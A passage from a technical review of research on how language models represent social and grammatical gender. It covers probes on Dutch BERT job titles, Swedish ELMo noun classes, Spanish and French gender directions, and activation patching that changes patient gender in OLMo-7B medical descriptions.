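The female forms score high, but gender is part of their meaning. "Directrice" means a female director, so its position on the female side is a lexical gender signal and says little about whether the model used "de vrouw". The sentences never combine a male subject with a female form, so they cannot separate the effect of the word from that of its context.

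The subject's contribution becomes visible when one compares unmarked titles after women and after men. If 40% of the titles in stereotypically female jobs fall on the male side after a male subject, the other 60% fall on the female side. Rearranged in this way, the same results are:

| Unmarked job titles | On the female side after a woman | On the female side after a man |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically female jobs | 60% | 60% |
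| Stereotypically male jobs | 9% | 7% |

Changing the subject from a man to a woman shifts the share by at most two percentage points, while changing the type of job shifts it by more than 50.

### Stereotype association and male default

The model associates job titles with gender stereotypes: the titles of stereotypically female jobs fall on the female side more often than not, even when the sentence is about a man. A male default cannot explain the 40% accuracy for these men. If the model treated unmarked titles as male, they would fall on the male side after "de man" whatever the job, and accuracy would be about as high for male nurses as for male truck drivers.

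The results also lean toward male. Titles of stereotypically male jobs are on the male side more than 90% of the time, but those of stereotypically female jobs are on the female side only 60% of the time. The paper lists 46 titles that have both forms. Women hold an average of 75% of the positions in the 27 stereotypically female jobs and 25% in the 19 stereotypically male ones. The two groups are about equally one-sided, so the choice of jobs does not seem to explain the difference. The separate female forms may be part of the explanation, since they leave the unmarked forms to refer mainly to men.

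Another possible reason is the position of the boundary between the two sides. The probe classifies a vector by the sign of

w·x + k

where k is a fixed number that the probe learns along with the weights. The paper's formula for scoring job titles omits k. If Klein and colleagues computed the scores in this way, the cut-off is not where the probe put it, and too many titles may count as male or as female. Even the probe's own boundary lies between words like "moeder" and words like "vader", and a job title without any gender association need not lie exactly there. The leaning toward male is therefore less certain than the difference between the two types of job.

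Counting how many job titles fall on each side of the cut-off can also miss a shift. Suppose "loodgieter" scores 3 after "de man" and 1 after "de vrouw". Its vector has moved toward female but is still on the male side, so the count does not change. Comparing the job titles' average scores, as An and colleagues did for names, would be more sensitive. Still, the titles of stereotypically female jobs fall on both sides of the cut-off, so a large shift should have moved some of them across it.

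### A difference that the direction cannot detect

The abstract of *Is She Even Relevant?* limits its conclusion to "the probed gender direction". The subtitle, *When BERT Ignores Explicit Gender Cues*, goes further than the experiment can support. Let c be what the context adds to the job title's vector. The subject then changes the gender score by

w·(c(woman) − c(man))

The difference between the two scores is zero if both contexts add the same thing, or if what they add differs only at right angles to w. Suppose w is (1, 0), and the vector of "loodgieter" is (2, −1) after "de vrouw" and (2, 1) after "de man". The score is 2 in both sentences, although the vectors differ in their second number.

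Such a mismatch might be expected because the probe learned its direction from words whose meaning includes gender. It therefore found a lexical direction, and its training did not require it to find what "de vrouw" adds to a neighbouring word. Klein and colleagues adapted the method from *The Birth of Bias* (van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues, 2022), which used it to follow gender in the input vectors of an English LSTM. Input vectors contain no gender information from context, so this limitation did not matter there.

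The choice of layer may add to the problem. BERT's final layer feeds the block that predicts the word at each position. The subject's gender is of little help in predicting "loodgieter", so it may be easier to find in earlier layers. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that they used one direction and one layer, and they recommend a layer-by-layer analysis. But the final layer is probably not the whole explanation, because Klafka and Ettinger, who trained their probes on the neighbouring words themselves, found the subject's gender in the final layer of the English BERT.

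In *Don't Forget About Pronouns*, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022) studied two English BERT models and a related model, ELECTRA. They hid the job title in sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she was caring" and took the vector at its position. They then subtracted the vector at that position when the pronoun was hidden too, which leaves what the pronoun adds. A probe predicted the pronoun's gender from this difference. In the top layer, its predictions correlated with the true values at 0.93 to 0.95, on test sentences whose nouns had not occurred in the training sentences. The vector at a job title's position can therefore take up a good deal of gender information from a pronoun. However, because the title was hidden, it could not contribute a stereotype association of its own, as "loodgieter" does in the Dutch sentences.

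Limisiewicz and Mareček also tested whether stereotype and stated gender occupy different parts of the vector. They measured how much a noun changes the model's choice between "he" and "she", as the average squared change in the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. They then removed the parts of ELECTRA's top-layer vectors that a second probe had used for stereotypes:

| ELECTRA's top layer | Effect of job titles that do not state gender | Effect of nouns that state gender |
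|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.367 | 1.360 |
| Stereotype parts removed | 0.124 | 0.100 |
| Same, but keeping parts more important for stated gender | 0.186 | 0.901 |

Removing all the stereotype parts also eliminated most of the effect of stated gender, so the two signals overlap. But they can be partly separated, because in the last row the effect of job titles fell by half and the effect of gendered nouns by only a third.

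Two results from left-to-right models count against a complete separation between gender from the word and gender from its context. Trinley and colleagues found that the part of the vector for a person's own pronoun overlaps with the part for the stereotype. An and colleagues saw names shift with the occupation along a direction that also came from words that state gender, so context can move a vector along a lexical direction. A partial mismatch in the Dutch model is plausible, but it may not explain the whole result.

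### A probe trained on the job titles

A direct test would train a new probe on the vectors of the unmarked job titles in the Dutch sentences, each labelled with the gender of the subject. Every title would occur equally often with both labels, as in Zhao and colleagues' test of ELMo, so recognising "loodgieter" would not help the probe. The test sentences should have new titles and new subjects, such as "de tante" if the training sentences had "de vrouw" and "de zus" (the sister). Otherwise the probe might recognise individual subjects without finding anything that female subjects have in common.

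High accuracy would mean that the vectors contain the stated gender but the original direction missed it. The angle between the new and old directions would then show how much the lexical and contextual signals differ. Accuracy near 50% would support the stronger claim that the job title's vector in this model's final layer hardly encodes the subject's gender, at least in a form that a linear probe can find.

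A simpler control is to replace the job title with a noun that has little gender association, such as "persoon" (person). If the vector for "persoon" moved to the female side after "de vrouw", the direction could register context, and the job titles would be failing to move because of their own associations. If "persoon" did not move either, the problem could be in the direction or in the model.

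In *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, the English–German system had the job-title vectors that revealed gender best. It also chose the right gender most often in its translations, in 64% of cases, compared with 46% for Spanish and 42% for French. With so few systems this is only a correlation, but it suggests that whether a job title's vector picks up gender from context can matter for the translation.

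However, *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (2025) describes cases where a probe correctly identified the speaker's gender from a system's internal vectors, but the translation used the wrong gender. One could test whether the Dutch model uses the stated gender by hiding a later pronoun that refers to the plumber and checking whether the model predicts a feminine one.

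### When a pronoun fails to change the translation

Translation shows whether a stated gender affects what a model produces. In "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books", an Italian translation should use "la bibliotecaria", and with "he" it should use "il bibliotecario". In *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025) tested three translation systems, OPUS-MT, NLLB-200 and mBART, on such pairs. They introduced minimal pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which both translations have the right gender. A system that always produces the stereotypical form gets half of the sentences right but none of the pairs.

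Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, repeated the test with Llama 2 and with TowerInstruct, a version of Llama 2 trained further for translation. The table gives the share of job titles with the right gender, and both papers count a title as wrong if their software could not detect its gender:

| Model | Female job, "she" | Female job, "he" | Male job, "he" | Male job, "she" | Minimal pair accuracy |
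|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 34.1% | 59.1% | 77.3% | 9.2% | 6.1% |
| NLLB-200 | 62.5% | 70.4% | 87.4% | 24.2% | 30.2% |
| mBART | 61.0% | 71.9% | 92.2% | 35.9% | 38.5% |
| Llama 2 | 39.5% | 70.2% | 90.2% | 9.9% | 13.1% |
| TowerInstruct | 65.4% | 58.4% | 86.5% | 40.9% | 36.7% |

"Female job" and "male job" again refer to the stereotype, this time based on US labour statistics. As in the Dutch model, the worst results are for women in stereotypically male jobs. "He" overrides a female stereotype more easily than "she" overrides a male one. For example, none of the first three systems translated "mechanic" as "la meccanica" when the pronoun was "she".

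But the pronoun has more influence on mBART's translations than the subject has on the Dutch vectors. If a cue never changed a title's gender, the accuracies for "she" and "he" with the same jobs could add up to at most 100%. The sums are 100% for stereotypically female jobs and 102% for stereotypically male ones in the Dutch model, compared with 133% and 128% in mBART. The pronoun must therefore change the form of the title in more than a quarter of mBART's pairs. The comparison is loose, because the Dutch figures are based on the position of a vector and the mBART figures on finished translations.

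The attention weights suggest that a model may process a cue before its output depends on it. TowerBase, the intermediate version between Llama 2 and TowerInstruct, was trained on more translation data than Llama 2 but not on instructions. In one attention head, the weight on the feminine pronoun rose from 0.11 in Llama 2 to 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. Minimal pair accuracy stayed at about 12% in TowerBase and rose only in TowerInstruct. The researchers point out that attention weights are not evidence of a cause.

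To measure the male default separately, the researchers replaced the pronoun with "they". Llama 2 used a masculine form in 85% of cases and TowerInstruct in 75%. These figures exclude titles whose gender the software could not detect. Masculine and feminine forms are both correct here, and Italian conventionally uses the masculine for a person of unknown gender. The researchers suggested that training on instructions improves the use of context and weakens the male default.

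A later result shows that a model can have a strong male default and still follow "she" when the sentence contains it. In the study in which Manna and colleagues switched off attention heads, the model TowerPlus had the highest minimal pair accuracy, from 64% for Italian to 87% for Spanish. It also had the strongest male default, with masculine forms in 89% to 93% of sentences with "they". A leaning toward male in the Dutch model's unmarked titles therefore does not by itself explain why "de vrouw" has so little effect.

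### A default in the model's fixed numbers

In an English LSTM, researchers traced the male default to numbers that are the same for every text. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, studied a left-to-right model trained on Wikipedia. For every word in its vocabulary, the model computes a score as a candidate for the next word:

score = d·h + k

Here h is the model's current vector, d is the candidate word's vector, and k is a fixed number for that word, called an intercept or bias term. The intercept is 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she". Because probabilities grow exponentially with the score, this difference of 1.66 makes "he" about 5.3 times as likely as "she", all else being equal. Much of the difference may reflect word frequency, since "he" was nearly four times as frequent in the training text.

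To trace the rest of the score, Jumelet and colleagues split h into β, which comes from a chosen phrase such as "the nun", and γ, which comes from everything else. The phrase then contributes d·β to the score. They start the split at the phrase and carry it forward word by word. An LSTM adds up several inputs and passes the sum through a curved function, so the effect of one input depends on the others. They therefore calculate how much adding an input to the sum changes the result, and average this over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. They can also follow the LSTM's internal intercepts instead of a phrase, which shows what the model would predict largely from its fixed numbers.

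Those internal intercepts also favour "he". With only their contribution and the output intercept, the model preferred "he" in every test sentence. Without the output intercept, it still preferred "he" in 92% to 98% of the sentences with nouns that state gender.

Words that state female gender could overcome this default, but stereotypes could not. The full model preferred "he" in 1.2% of sentences after two nouns such as "nun" and "bride", and in 84.6% after two stereotypically female job titles. The Dutch vectors show the opposite pattern, since a female stereotype often puts a title on the female side and a female subject hardly moves it. But the two experiments measure different things. A pronoun's gender depends on the person it refers to, so the gender of "nun" is very useful for predicting the pronoun. An unmarked Dutch title has the same form for women and men, so the subject's gender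 doesn't help predict that form.

A model's default is not always the more common form. The same LSTM treated singular as the default for verbs, although the plural forms of the test verbs were more than five times as common in its training text. Jumelet and colleagues found similar results in a second LSTM, but they did not test Transformers.

*Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) reports that a bias term in the block that predicts words in BERT and GPT-2 makes frequent words more likely and rare ones less likely. Such a term could favour "he" over "she" in a prediction, but it cannot have put the Dutch job titles on the male side, because Klein and colleagues took the titles' vectors from the layer before that block. If those titles do lean male, the cause must be in the earlier parts of the model, which learned from books how often an unmarked title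 refers to a man.

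## Nouns whose grammatical gender is read less well when context is added

In the previous experiments, a model could infer a person's gender from the sentence. Veeman and Basirat (2020), in *An exploration of the encoding of grammatical gender in word embeddings*, studied grammatical gender and found that adding context made it harder to identify. Their classifier identified the gender of Swedish nouns best from ELMo's layer 0 and less well from each layer above it.

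Swedish nouns are either neuter, such as "hus" (house), or common, such as "bil" (car). Neither class is male or female. The indefinite article ("ett hus", "en bil") and the definite ending ("huset", "bilen") both show the class. Danish works the same way, and Dutch has a similar division for most nouns. A noun's class doesn't change with context, though the surrounding words can confirm it.

### Accuracy by layer

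Veeman and Basirat first trained a small neural network to predict gender from static embeddings, using 90% of the nouns in each language for training and the rest for testing. It was right for 93.6% of the test nouns in Swedish, 91.8% in Danish and 93.3% in Dutch. Always answering "common" would have been right for 68% to 75%.

They tested ELMo only in Swedish, with slightly more than 10,000 vectors of nouns from annotated sentences:

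| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.82% | 0.168 |
| 1 | 92.13% | 0.260 |
| 2 | 91.24% | 0.274 |

Veeman and Basirat base their explanation on the finding by Peters and colleagues that ELMo's layer 0 represents a word's form well but its meaning poorly, and that the upper layers add meaning. They argue that the classifier makes very little use of meaning, so what the upper layers add acts like noise. The form of a Swedish noun can show its class, as in "huset". The Dutch BERT in *Is She Even Relevant?* likewise responded strongly to female endings on job titles and weakly to female subjects.

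The drop is small, however, with only about 26 more errors at layer 2 than at layer 0 in a test set of about 1,000 vectors. Repeated nouns may also explain part of it. The Swedish data for the static embeddings contained only about 5,500 different nouns, so many of the 10,000 ELMo vectors probably belong to nouns that occur more than once. Veeman and Basirat do not report keeping all occurrences of a noun on the same side of the train-test split. At layer 0, "huset" has the same vector every time, so a classifier that memorised it in training will get it right in the test. In the upper layers its vector varies with the sentence and is harder to recognise, so accuracy could fall even if these layers held just as much information about gender.

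*Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models* (Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by never using the same word for training and testing. On average over 32 languages, its probe identified a noun's gender with an accuracy of 87.2% from multilingual BERT, 88.6% from XLM-R, a similar model, and 80.9% from static embeddings. The two models differ from static embeddings in more than their use of context, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of context, but it gives no sign that context lowers accuracy.

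The noun itself probably still matters most. Acs and colleagues ran 247 tests, which covered number, case and tense as well as gender. On average, hiding the word being tested lowered multilingual BERT's accuracy from 90.4% to 75.8%, while hiding the two words on either side lowered it only to 86.0%.

In *Universal Patterns of Grammatical Gender in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Schröter and Basirat (2025) found the opposite trend to the one in ELMo. They measured how much a noun's vector in multilingual BERT reduces uncertainty about the noun's gender. In seven languages, including Danish, German and Italian, this reduction generally grew from layer 0 to a peak between layers 9 and 11, then shrank slightly. For Italian, it averaged 0.82 in the lower half of the model and 0.88 in the upper half.

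The results probably differ partly because multilingual BERT splits many nouns into pieces, and the average of the pieces' layer-0 vectors may represent the noun poorly, whereas ELMo's layer 0 represents the whole word. Schröter and Basirat's linear classifier is also less able to memorise nouns than Veeman and Basirat's network with 2,048 hidden units. The decline in Swedish is therefore weak evidence that context generally obscures grammatical gender.

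### Removing articles from the training text

In their third experiment, Veeman and Basirat changed the text used to train static embeddings. They trained fastText, which also uses pieces of a word's spelling, on three versions of the Swedish Wikipedia:

| Training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full text | 91.37% |
| Without articles | 85.61% |
| Stemmed (word endings cut off) | 84.66% |

Always answering "common" would be right about 70% of the time, so taking out the articles removed more than a quarter of the classifier's advantage over that baseline. Veeman and Basirat conclude that much of the gender information comes from the relationship between nouns and articles. They add that stemming may also make the embeddings worse in general, so the loss of agreement may not explain all of the last drop.

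Most of the advantage survived, perhaps because fastText can still pick up gender from spelling. Kann (2019), in *Grammatical Gender, Neo-Whorfianism, and Word Embeddings*, ruled this out with word2vec, which ignores spelling. Kann trained it on Wikipedia text in nine languages, including Spanish, French and Russian, and tested only nouns for things. In one version of the text, Kann put every word in its dictionary form, so "la llave bonita" (the pretty key) became "el llave bonito".

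With ordinary text, Kann's classifier did up to 30 percentage points better than a baseline that always chose the more common gender. When the words around the nouns were in dictionary form, it was not significantly better than the baseline in any language. This is strong evidence that static embeddings learn the gender of such nouns mainly from agreement.

A weaker trace of gender may remain in the words people or models choose. In *What an Elegant Bridge* (2024), classifiers predicted a noun's gender better than chance from the adjectives that a large language model used to describe it. The adjectives had been translated into English, where they do not change with gender. The classifiers also worked in languages they had not been trained on.

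### Two meanings of "gender comes from context"

Veeman and Basirat found that accuracy fell when they added context in ELMo and when they removed it from the training text. These results are compatible because the two experiments changed different kinds of context. Removing articles from the training text affects what a model can learn about "hus" and store in the word's vector. Moving from layer 0 to layer 2 of ELMo mixes in information from the particular sentence where the word appears.

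"Gender comes from context" can therefore mean two things. "Ett" appears before "hus" many times in the training data, so the model's stored vector for "hus" takes on information about its gender class. This lexical gender signal is present in every sentence, even one without an article, although it originally came from other words. When the trained model processes "ett hus", attention or a recurrent layer may also pass information from "ett" to "hus". This contextual gender signal disappears if "ett" is deleted.

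Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2024), in *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models using few-shot learning*, showed how the context a noun appears in during training can become a stored signal of its gender. They trained an LSTM and a small left-to-right Transformer on French and then gave each a new noun. The noun's initial vector was the average of two existing nouns of opposite gender, such as "bague" (ring, feminine) and "bracelet" (masculine). They then trained each model for one step on one to ten sentences such as "j'ai vu la [noun]" (I saw the [noun]), in which "la" marks the noun as feminine. They updated only the embedding layer, which holds the word vectors.

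In the test, the model had to choose between "vert" and "verte" (green) after "je ne vois pas de [noun]" (I don't see any [noun]), where only the noun indicates the gender. After a single training sentence, the LSTM chose the right form 96.5% of the time for masculine nouns and 82.4% for feminine ones. The test sentence did not contain the article from training, but the model had stored its effect. Most of the change was in the vectors of the new noun and the other words in the training sentences. The Transformer's vector for "le" also changed, even when the training sentences did not contain "le", so the noun's own vector may not hold the whole effect.

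A model may store a noun's gender without using a general rule to choose its article. In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) looked for changes to a model's parameters that would switch one German article to another for a particular gender and case. They found that these changes often affected articles for other genders and cases too, and concluded that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations.

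### Grammatical and social gender directions

Agreement leaves a signal in a noun's vector, so a gender direction built from words for people can also pick up grammatical gender. Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019) used the difference between "lui" (he) and "lei" (she) in Italian static embeddings as such a direction in *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?* "Secolo" (century, masculine) scored 0.073 toward male and "zuppa" (soup, feminine) 0.079 toward female. On the corresponding English direction, "manager" scored 0.06 toward male and "nurse" 0.10 toward female. The effect of grammatical gender on the Italian nouns was roughly as large as the effect of stereotypes on the English job titles.

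Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan (2022) point out in *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings of Gendered Languages* that this can distort measurements of social bias. *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020) reports that noun class has a larger effect than the association of career words such as "business" with men.

When Gonen and colleagues subtracted a direction built from words for people, every noun's score on that direction became zero, but nouns of the same gender still had more similar vectors. The difference in average similarity between same-gender and different-gender pairs fell only from 0.057 to 0.049, compared with 0.009 for the English translations of these pairs. A direction for noun class therefore has to come from nouns for things.

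### Templates and Wikipedia sentences in Spanish and French

Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, looked for a grammatical gender direction in the final-layer vectors of four encoder models: BETO for Spanish, CamemBERT for French, and multilingual BERT and XLM-R for both. They used 5,988 Spanish and 5,998 French nouns for things, half of them masculine and half feminine.

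They placed each noun in ten short templates with neutral content and also collected Wikipedia sentences containing it. The templates keep the topic constant, whereas Wikipedia sentences may add social associations. They compared three ways of estimating the direction:

- The centroid method is the difference of means.
- A linear support vector machine is a linear probe that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the genders, so its direction depends mainly on the nouns closest to the boundary.
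- Linear discriminant analysis also starts from the difference of means, but gives less weight to numbers that vary widely within each gender. If the means differ by 1 in two uncorrelated numbers with variances of 1 and 4, the direction is along (1, 0.25) instead of (1, 1).

They also tried giving less weight to nouns whose vectors lie close to a social gender direction, which they built from male and female words.

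To evaluate a direction, Xiao and Li subtracted each vector's component along it and compared the gap between masculine and feminine words before and after:

R = 1 − (noun gap after / noun gap before)

P = occupation gap after / occupation gap before

R measures how much grammatical leakage the subtraction removes from nouns that were not used to estimate the direction. P measures how much of the gap the subtraction preserves within 100 pairs of occupation words, such as "actor" and "actriz" (actress). Ideally both are 1. The trade-off score is their harmonic mean, 2RP/(R + P).

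The paper describes the gap in two ways. According to one description, it is a gap along the grammatical direction itself. But after the subtraction every vector scores zero on that direction, so R would always be 1 and P always 0. The results fit only the other description, a gap along a social gender direction. A low P then means that the grammatical direction overlaps with the social one. On average across models and contexts, the centroid method had the best trade-off:

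| Method | R | P | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 0.930 | 0.821 | 0.870 |
| Support vector machine | 0.767 | 0.795 | 0.771 |
| Discriminant analysis | 0.442 | 0.869 | 0.578 |

Xiao and Li infer that grammatical gender is better described as a shift between two groups of vectors than as a boundary between them. But the measure favours the centroid method. If the gap is the difference between the two groups' averages, subtracting the component along that difference closes the gap completely for the nouns used to estimate the difference, whichever direction the gap is measured along. With thousands of nouns, the averages for the remaining nouns will be very similar to those for the nouns used in the estimate, so a high R is almost guaranteed.

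They also conclude that unweighted templates give the best direction. Using the centroid method without weights, templates removed slightly more leakage than Wikipedia sentences in all six settings, by 0.007 to 0.016. The trade-off scores are less clear:

| Setting | P, templates | P, Wikipedia | Trade-off, templates | Trade-off, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, BETO | 0.921 | 0.914 | 0.949 | 0.939 |
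| Spanish, multilingual BERT | 0.783 | 0.812 | 0.870 | 0.884 |
| Spanish, XLM-R | 0.829 | 0.859 | 0.888 | 0.901 |
| French, CamemBERT | 0.784 | 0.729 | 0.875 | 0.837 |
| French, multilingual BERT | 0.767 | 0.742 | 0.855 | 0.836 |
| French, XLM-R | 0.759 | 0.778 | 0.855 | 0.860 |

Templates and Wikipedia sentences each do better in three settings, with averages of 0.882 for templates and 0.876 for Wikipedia. Weighting the nouns lowered the trade-off score in most settings. The results therefore support leaving out the weights more clearly than they support using templates instead of natural text.

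### Articles in the templates

The templates control for topic but not for agreement. Xiao and Li adjusted them for articles and agreement where necessary, so a feminine Spanish noun may follow "la" where a masculine one follows "el". Let b be what a noun's vector contains in any sentence and c what the article and other agreeing words add. The difference of means is then

(average b of feminine nouns − average b of masculine nouns) + (c(feminine) − c(masculine))

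Averaging over thousands of nouns removes most differences in topic, but it cannot remove the effect of agreeing words, because these always match the noun's gender. In otherwise identical templates, agreement is the only systematic difference in context. Testing on other nouns does not help, since they come with the same articles. The comparison with Wikipedia does not help either, since nouns there also occur with agreeing words.

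This matters less if the goal is only to remove noun class from a measure of social bias, because both parts should be removed in that case. But the direction cannot show how much of the gender signal comes from the nouns themselves.

Sentences without agreement would be a better control. In French, one could use "pas de [noun]", as Sukumaran and colleagues did, and in Spanish "sin [noun]" ("without [noun]"). If masculine and feminine nouns were still just as far apart along the direction from the templates, the articles would have contributed little. One could also put the wrong article before a noun, as in "el mesa", and measure how far "mesa" shifts toward the masculine side. This would show how much the article affects its vector.

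## Changing the gender held at one layer of a medical text

Veeman and Basirat's classifier could identify the gender of most Swedish nouns from ELMo's vectors, but this does not show that ELMo uses that information to predict "en" or "ett". A probe finds whatever pattern separates the labelled vectors, even if the rest of the model ignores it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compares models trained on tasks that required a property, such as a verb's tense, with models trained on tasks for which it was irrelevant. Probes could read the property about equally well in both cases. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a survey of the method, describes a related experiment in which researchers removed the information that a probe had used from a model's vectors. The model's predictions did not always get much worse.

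The opposite mismatch also occurs. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision models that count the objects in an image. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the objects' vectors, but changing those vectors did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, changing them did affect the answer, although probes could recover little about the count.

A probe could detect gender information in Wisniewski and colleagues' translation system, but the system made little use of it and usually failed to produce the right pronoun for feminine nouns.

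### Replacing a vector and watching the output

The value patching of cues in biographies is based on activation patching, which tests whether a model uses a piece of information. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the researcher saves one token's vector from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and inserts it into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer shifts from "Rome" toward "Paris", the saved vector contains information that distinguishes the two prompts, and the later layers use it.

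A failed replacement is harder to interpret because the information may be at another token or layer, or in several places at once. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) shows mathematically that replacing a vector in only one place can miss effects that depend on a combination of places.

### Male and female patients in OLMo-7B

In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Hiba Ahsan and colleagues used activation patching to change the gender of invented patients. Earlier research had found that 97% of the rheumatoid arthritis patients GPT-4 described were women, compared with about 66% of real patients.

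Ahsan and colleagues worked mainly with OLMo-7B-Instruct, a left-to-right model with 32 layers. They asked it to describe a patient with a named condition, including demographic information, without giving the patient's gender. They ran ten versions of the request 100 times each, which produced 1,000 descriptions per condition. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, the patient was a woman in 98% of the descriptions, while women make up about 64% of people with the disease in US studies. For multiple sclerosis, the figures were 94% and about 76%.

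To find out where they could change the gender, they ran the model on "The patient is Male" and saved the output of the feed-forward block for "Male" at every layer. They then put this output in place of the one for a single token of the request, in the same layer, and repeated this for each token and layer. The measure was a rewrite score:

(p′ − p) / (1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the model gives the patient's gender as "Male" before the replacement, and p′ is the probability afterwards. If the probability rises from 0.06 to 0.53, the score is 0.47/0.94, or 0.5, so the replacement achieved half of the possible increase. On average over six conditions that the model associates too strongly with women, the replacement worked at the last token of the condition's name in layer 18.

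Ahsan and colleagues then generated another 1,000 descriptions per condition with the replacement at this position. At its original strength, the "Male" activation did not change the patient's gender. When they multiplied it by two or more, every patient with sarcoidosis or multiple sclerosis was male.

They report that the patient's other attributes stayed the same. In their example, Ms. Sarah Johnson, aged 42, becomes Mr. John Smith, aged 45, and both have multiple sclerosis, high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes. Small differences, such as the one in age, are likely even without a replacement, because the model samples its words at random. Comparing average ages and the frequency of other diseases across all the descriptions would be a stronger test than one example.

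The condition itself survives because the replacement changes only one of the many contributions to the token's vector. With the replacement, the vector after layer 18 is

v₁₈ = v₁₇ + a₁₈ + c·f(Male)

where c is the scaling factor and f(Male) is the saved output. Everything that the first 17 layers have collected about multiple sclerosis is still in v₁₇.

### The same replacement in other models

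Three other models also produced mostly male patients after the replacement, but the layer and the effect of scaling differed. The table shows the share of male patients:

| Model | Layer | Condition | Before | Unscaled | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 of 32 | Multiple sclerosis | 7% | 23% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 of 32 | Sarcoidosis | 6% | 19% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 of 42 | Multiple sclerosis | 2% | 83% | 85% |
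| Gemma-2-9B | 16 of 42 | Sarcoidosis | 7% | 92% | 92% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 39 of 64 | Multiple sclerosis | 10% | 96% | 96% |

For sarcoidosis, OLMo-2-32B did not describe too many women in the first place, so there was no bias to reverse.

Llama's layer 5 is hardly a middle layer. The abstract of the first version of *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, from February 2025, placed gender in the "middle" feed-forward layers. The published abstract, from November, omits the word "middle".

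### Gender retrieved from the name of a condition

The experiments with "Male" show where a male signal can change the patient's gender, but not whether the activation it replaced contained a female association. That association could be elsewhere, and a strong male signal at this position might override it.

A second experiment gives better evidence of what a condition's own activation contains, because its two prompts differed only in the condition. Ahsan and colleagues took the activation of "prostate" from the same request with prostate cancer as the condition. When scaled, this activation also made the model describe every patient with sarcoidosis or multiple sclerosis as a man. To change men to women, they used colon cancer, for which OLMo-7B described a woman only 8% of the time. Inserting the activation of "preeclampsia", a complication of pregnancy, raised the share of women to 96%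 without scaling and to 100% when they doubled the activation.

Neither request states the patient's gender, so the gender information in these activations must have come from the name of the condition. That makes it a lexical signal, even though the researchers found it in layer 18. A signal that appears only in later layers is therefore not always contextual.

The activations may carry the disease rather than gender. If the "preeclampsia" activation made the model write about a pregnancy, the patient would have to be a woman. A test outside medicine makes this less likely, at least for "prostate". Ahsan and colleagues collected 46 sentences such as "The nurse was fired because she…", in which OLMo-7B had used a female pronoun for someone with a stereotypically female job. They used 20 to choose a scaling factor of 5. Inserting the "prostate" activation changed the pronoun to a male one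 in 25 of the other 26, and the examples they give contain nothing about the prostate. Whether the activations carry gender or the disease, the signal comes from the disease's name.

Late retrieval is especially likely for rare disease names because tokenizers split them into pieces. Llama's tokenizer splits "sarcoidosis" into "sarc", "oid" and "osis". Many diseases share the ending "osis", so its layer-0 vector cannot contain an association specific to sarcoidosis. The model has to combine the pieces first, as it does with split first names. Suppose a probe found no gender at "osis" in layer 0 of "She has sarcoidosis" but detected "female" there in layer 10. The signal could have come from "she" or from the disease name alone. Running the model on the name without the sentence would help distinguish these two sources.

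Models also seem to retrieve the stereotype associations of job titles after layer 0 but before layer 18. Prakash and Lee (2024), in *Interpreting Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models unfinished sentences such as "The doctor said that" and recorded whether they preferred "he" or "she" as the next word. They then replaced the feed-forward outputs at the job title's last token with the unscaled outputs from a job of the opposite stereotype, either "nanny" or "wrestler". Replacing the outputs in layers 1 to 5 together reversed the preference in 75% of the samples for LLaMA-3-8B and 73% for Mistral-7B, but in fewer for LLaMA-2-7B. The text the models then generated usually still mentioned the original job.

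Some failures occurred because words were split into several tokens. "Entrepreneur" is three tokens, so replacing the output at only the last one could leave gender information at the other two. When Prakash and Lee paired it with "librarian", which also has three tokens, and replaced the outputs at all three, the preference reversed. *Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) also traces gender bias to the lowest feed-forward blocks at the last token of the job title, in GPT2-XL and GPT-J.

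The best layer for a replacement need not be the layer where the model retrieves the association. An early replacement may have little effect if later blocks add the original association again, and a late one may have no effect because other tokens have already received the information. Geva and colleagues measured when this transfer happens for facts about named subjects. They blocked attention from the last token of the prompt to the subject, a few layers at a time. Doing this in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. In OLMo-7B, a new signal at layer 18 may therefore arrive late enough to last and early enough for other tokens to receive it.

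### Activations larger than the model's own

The two models in which every patient became a man, OLMo-7B and Llama, are also the two that needed scaling. A model might need it if the inserted activation is too weak to outweigh the female score already present. Suppose that positive gender scores are female, and that the last token of "multiple sclerosis" has a score of 2 before the feed-forward block of layer 18, which normally adds 1. Replacing that 1 with a "Male" activation that has a score of −1.5 gives 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is still female. Doubling the activation gives 2 − 3 = −1, which is male.

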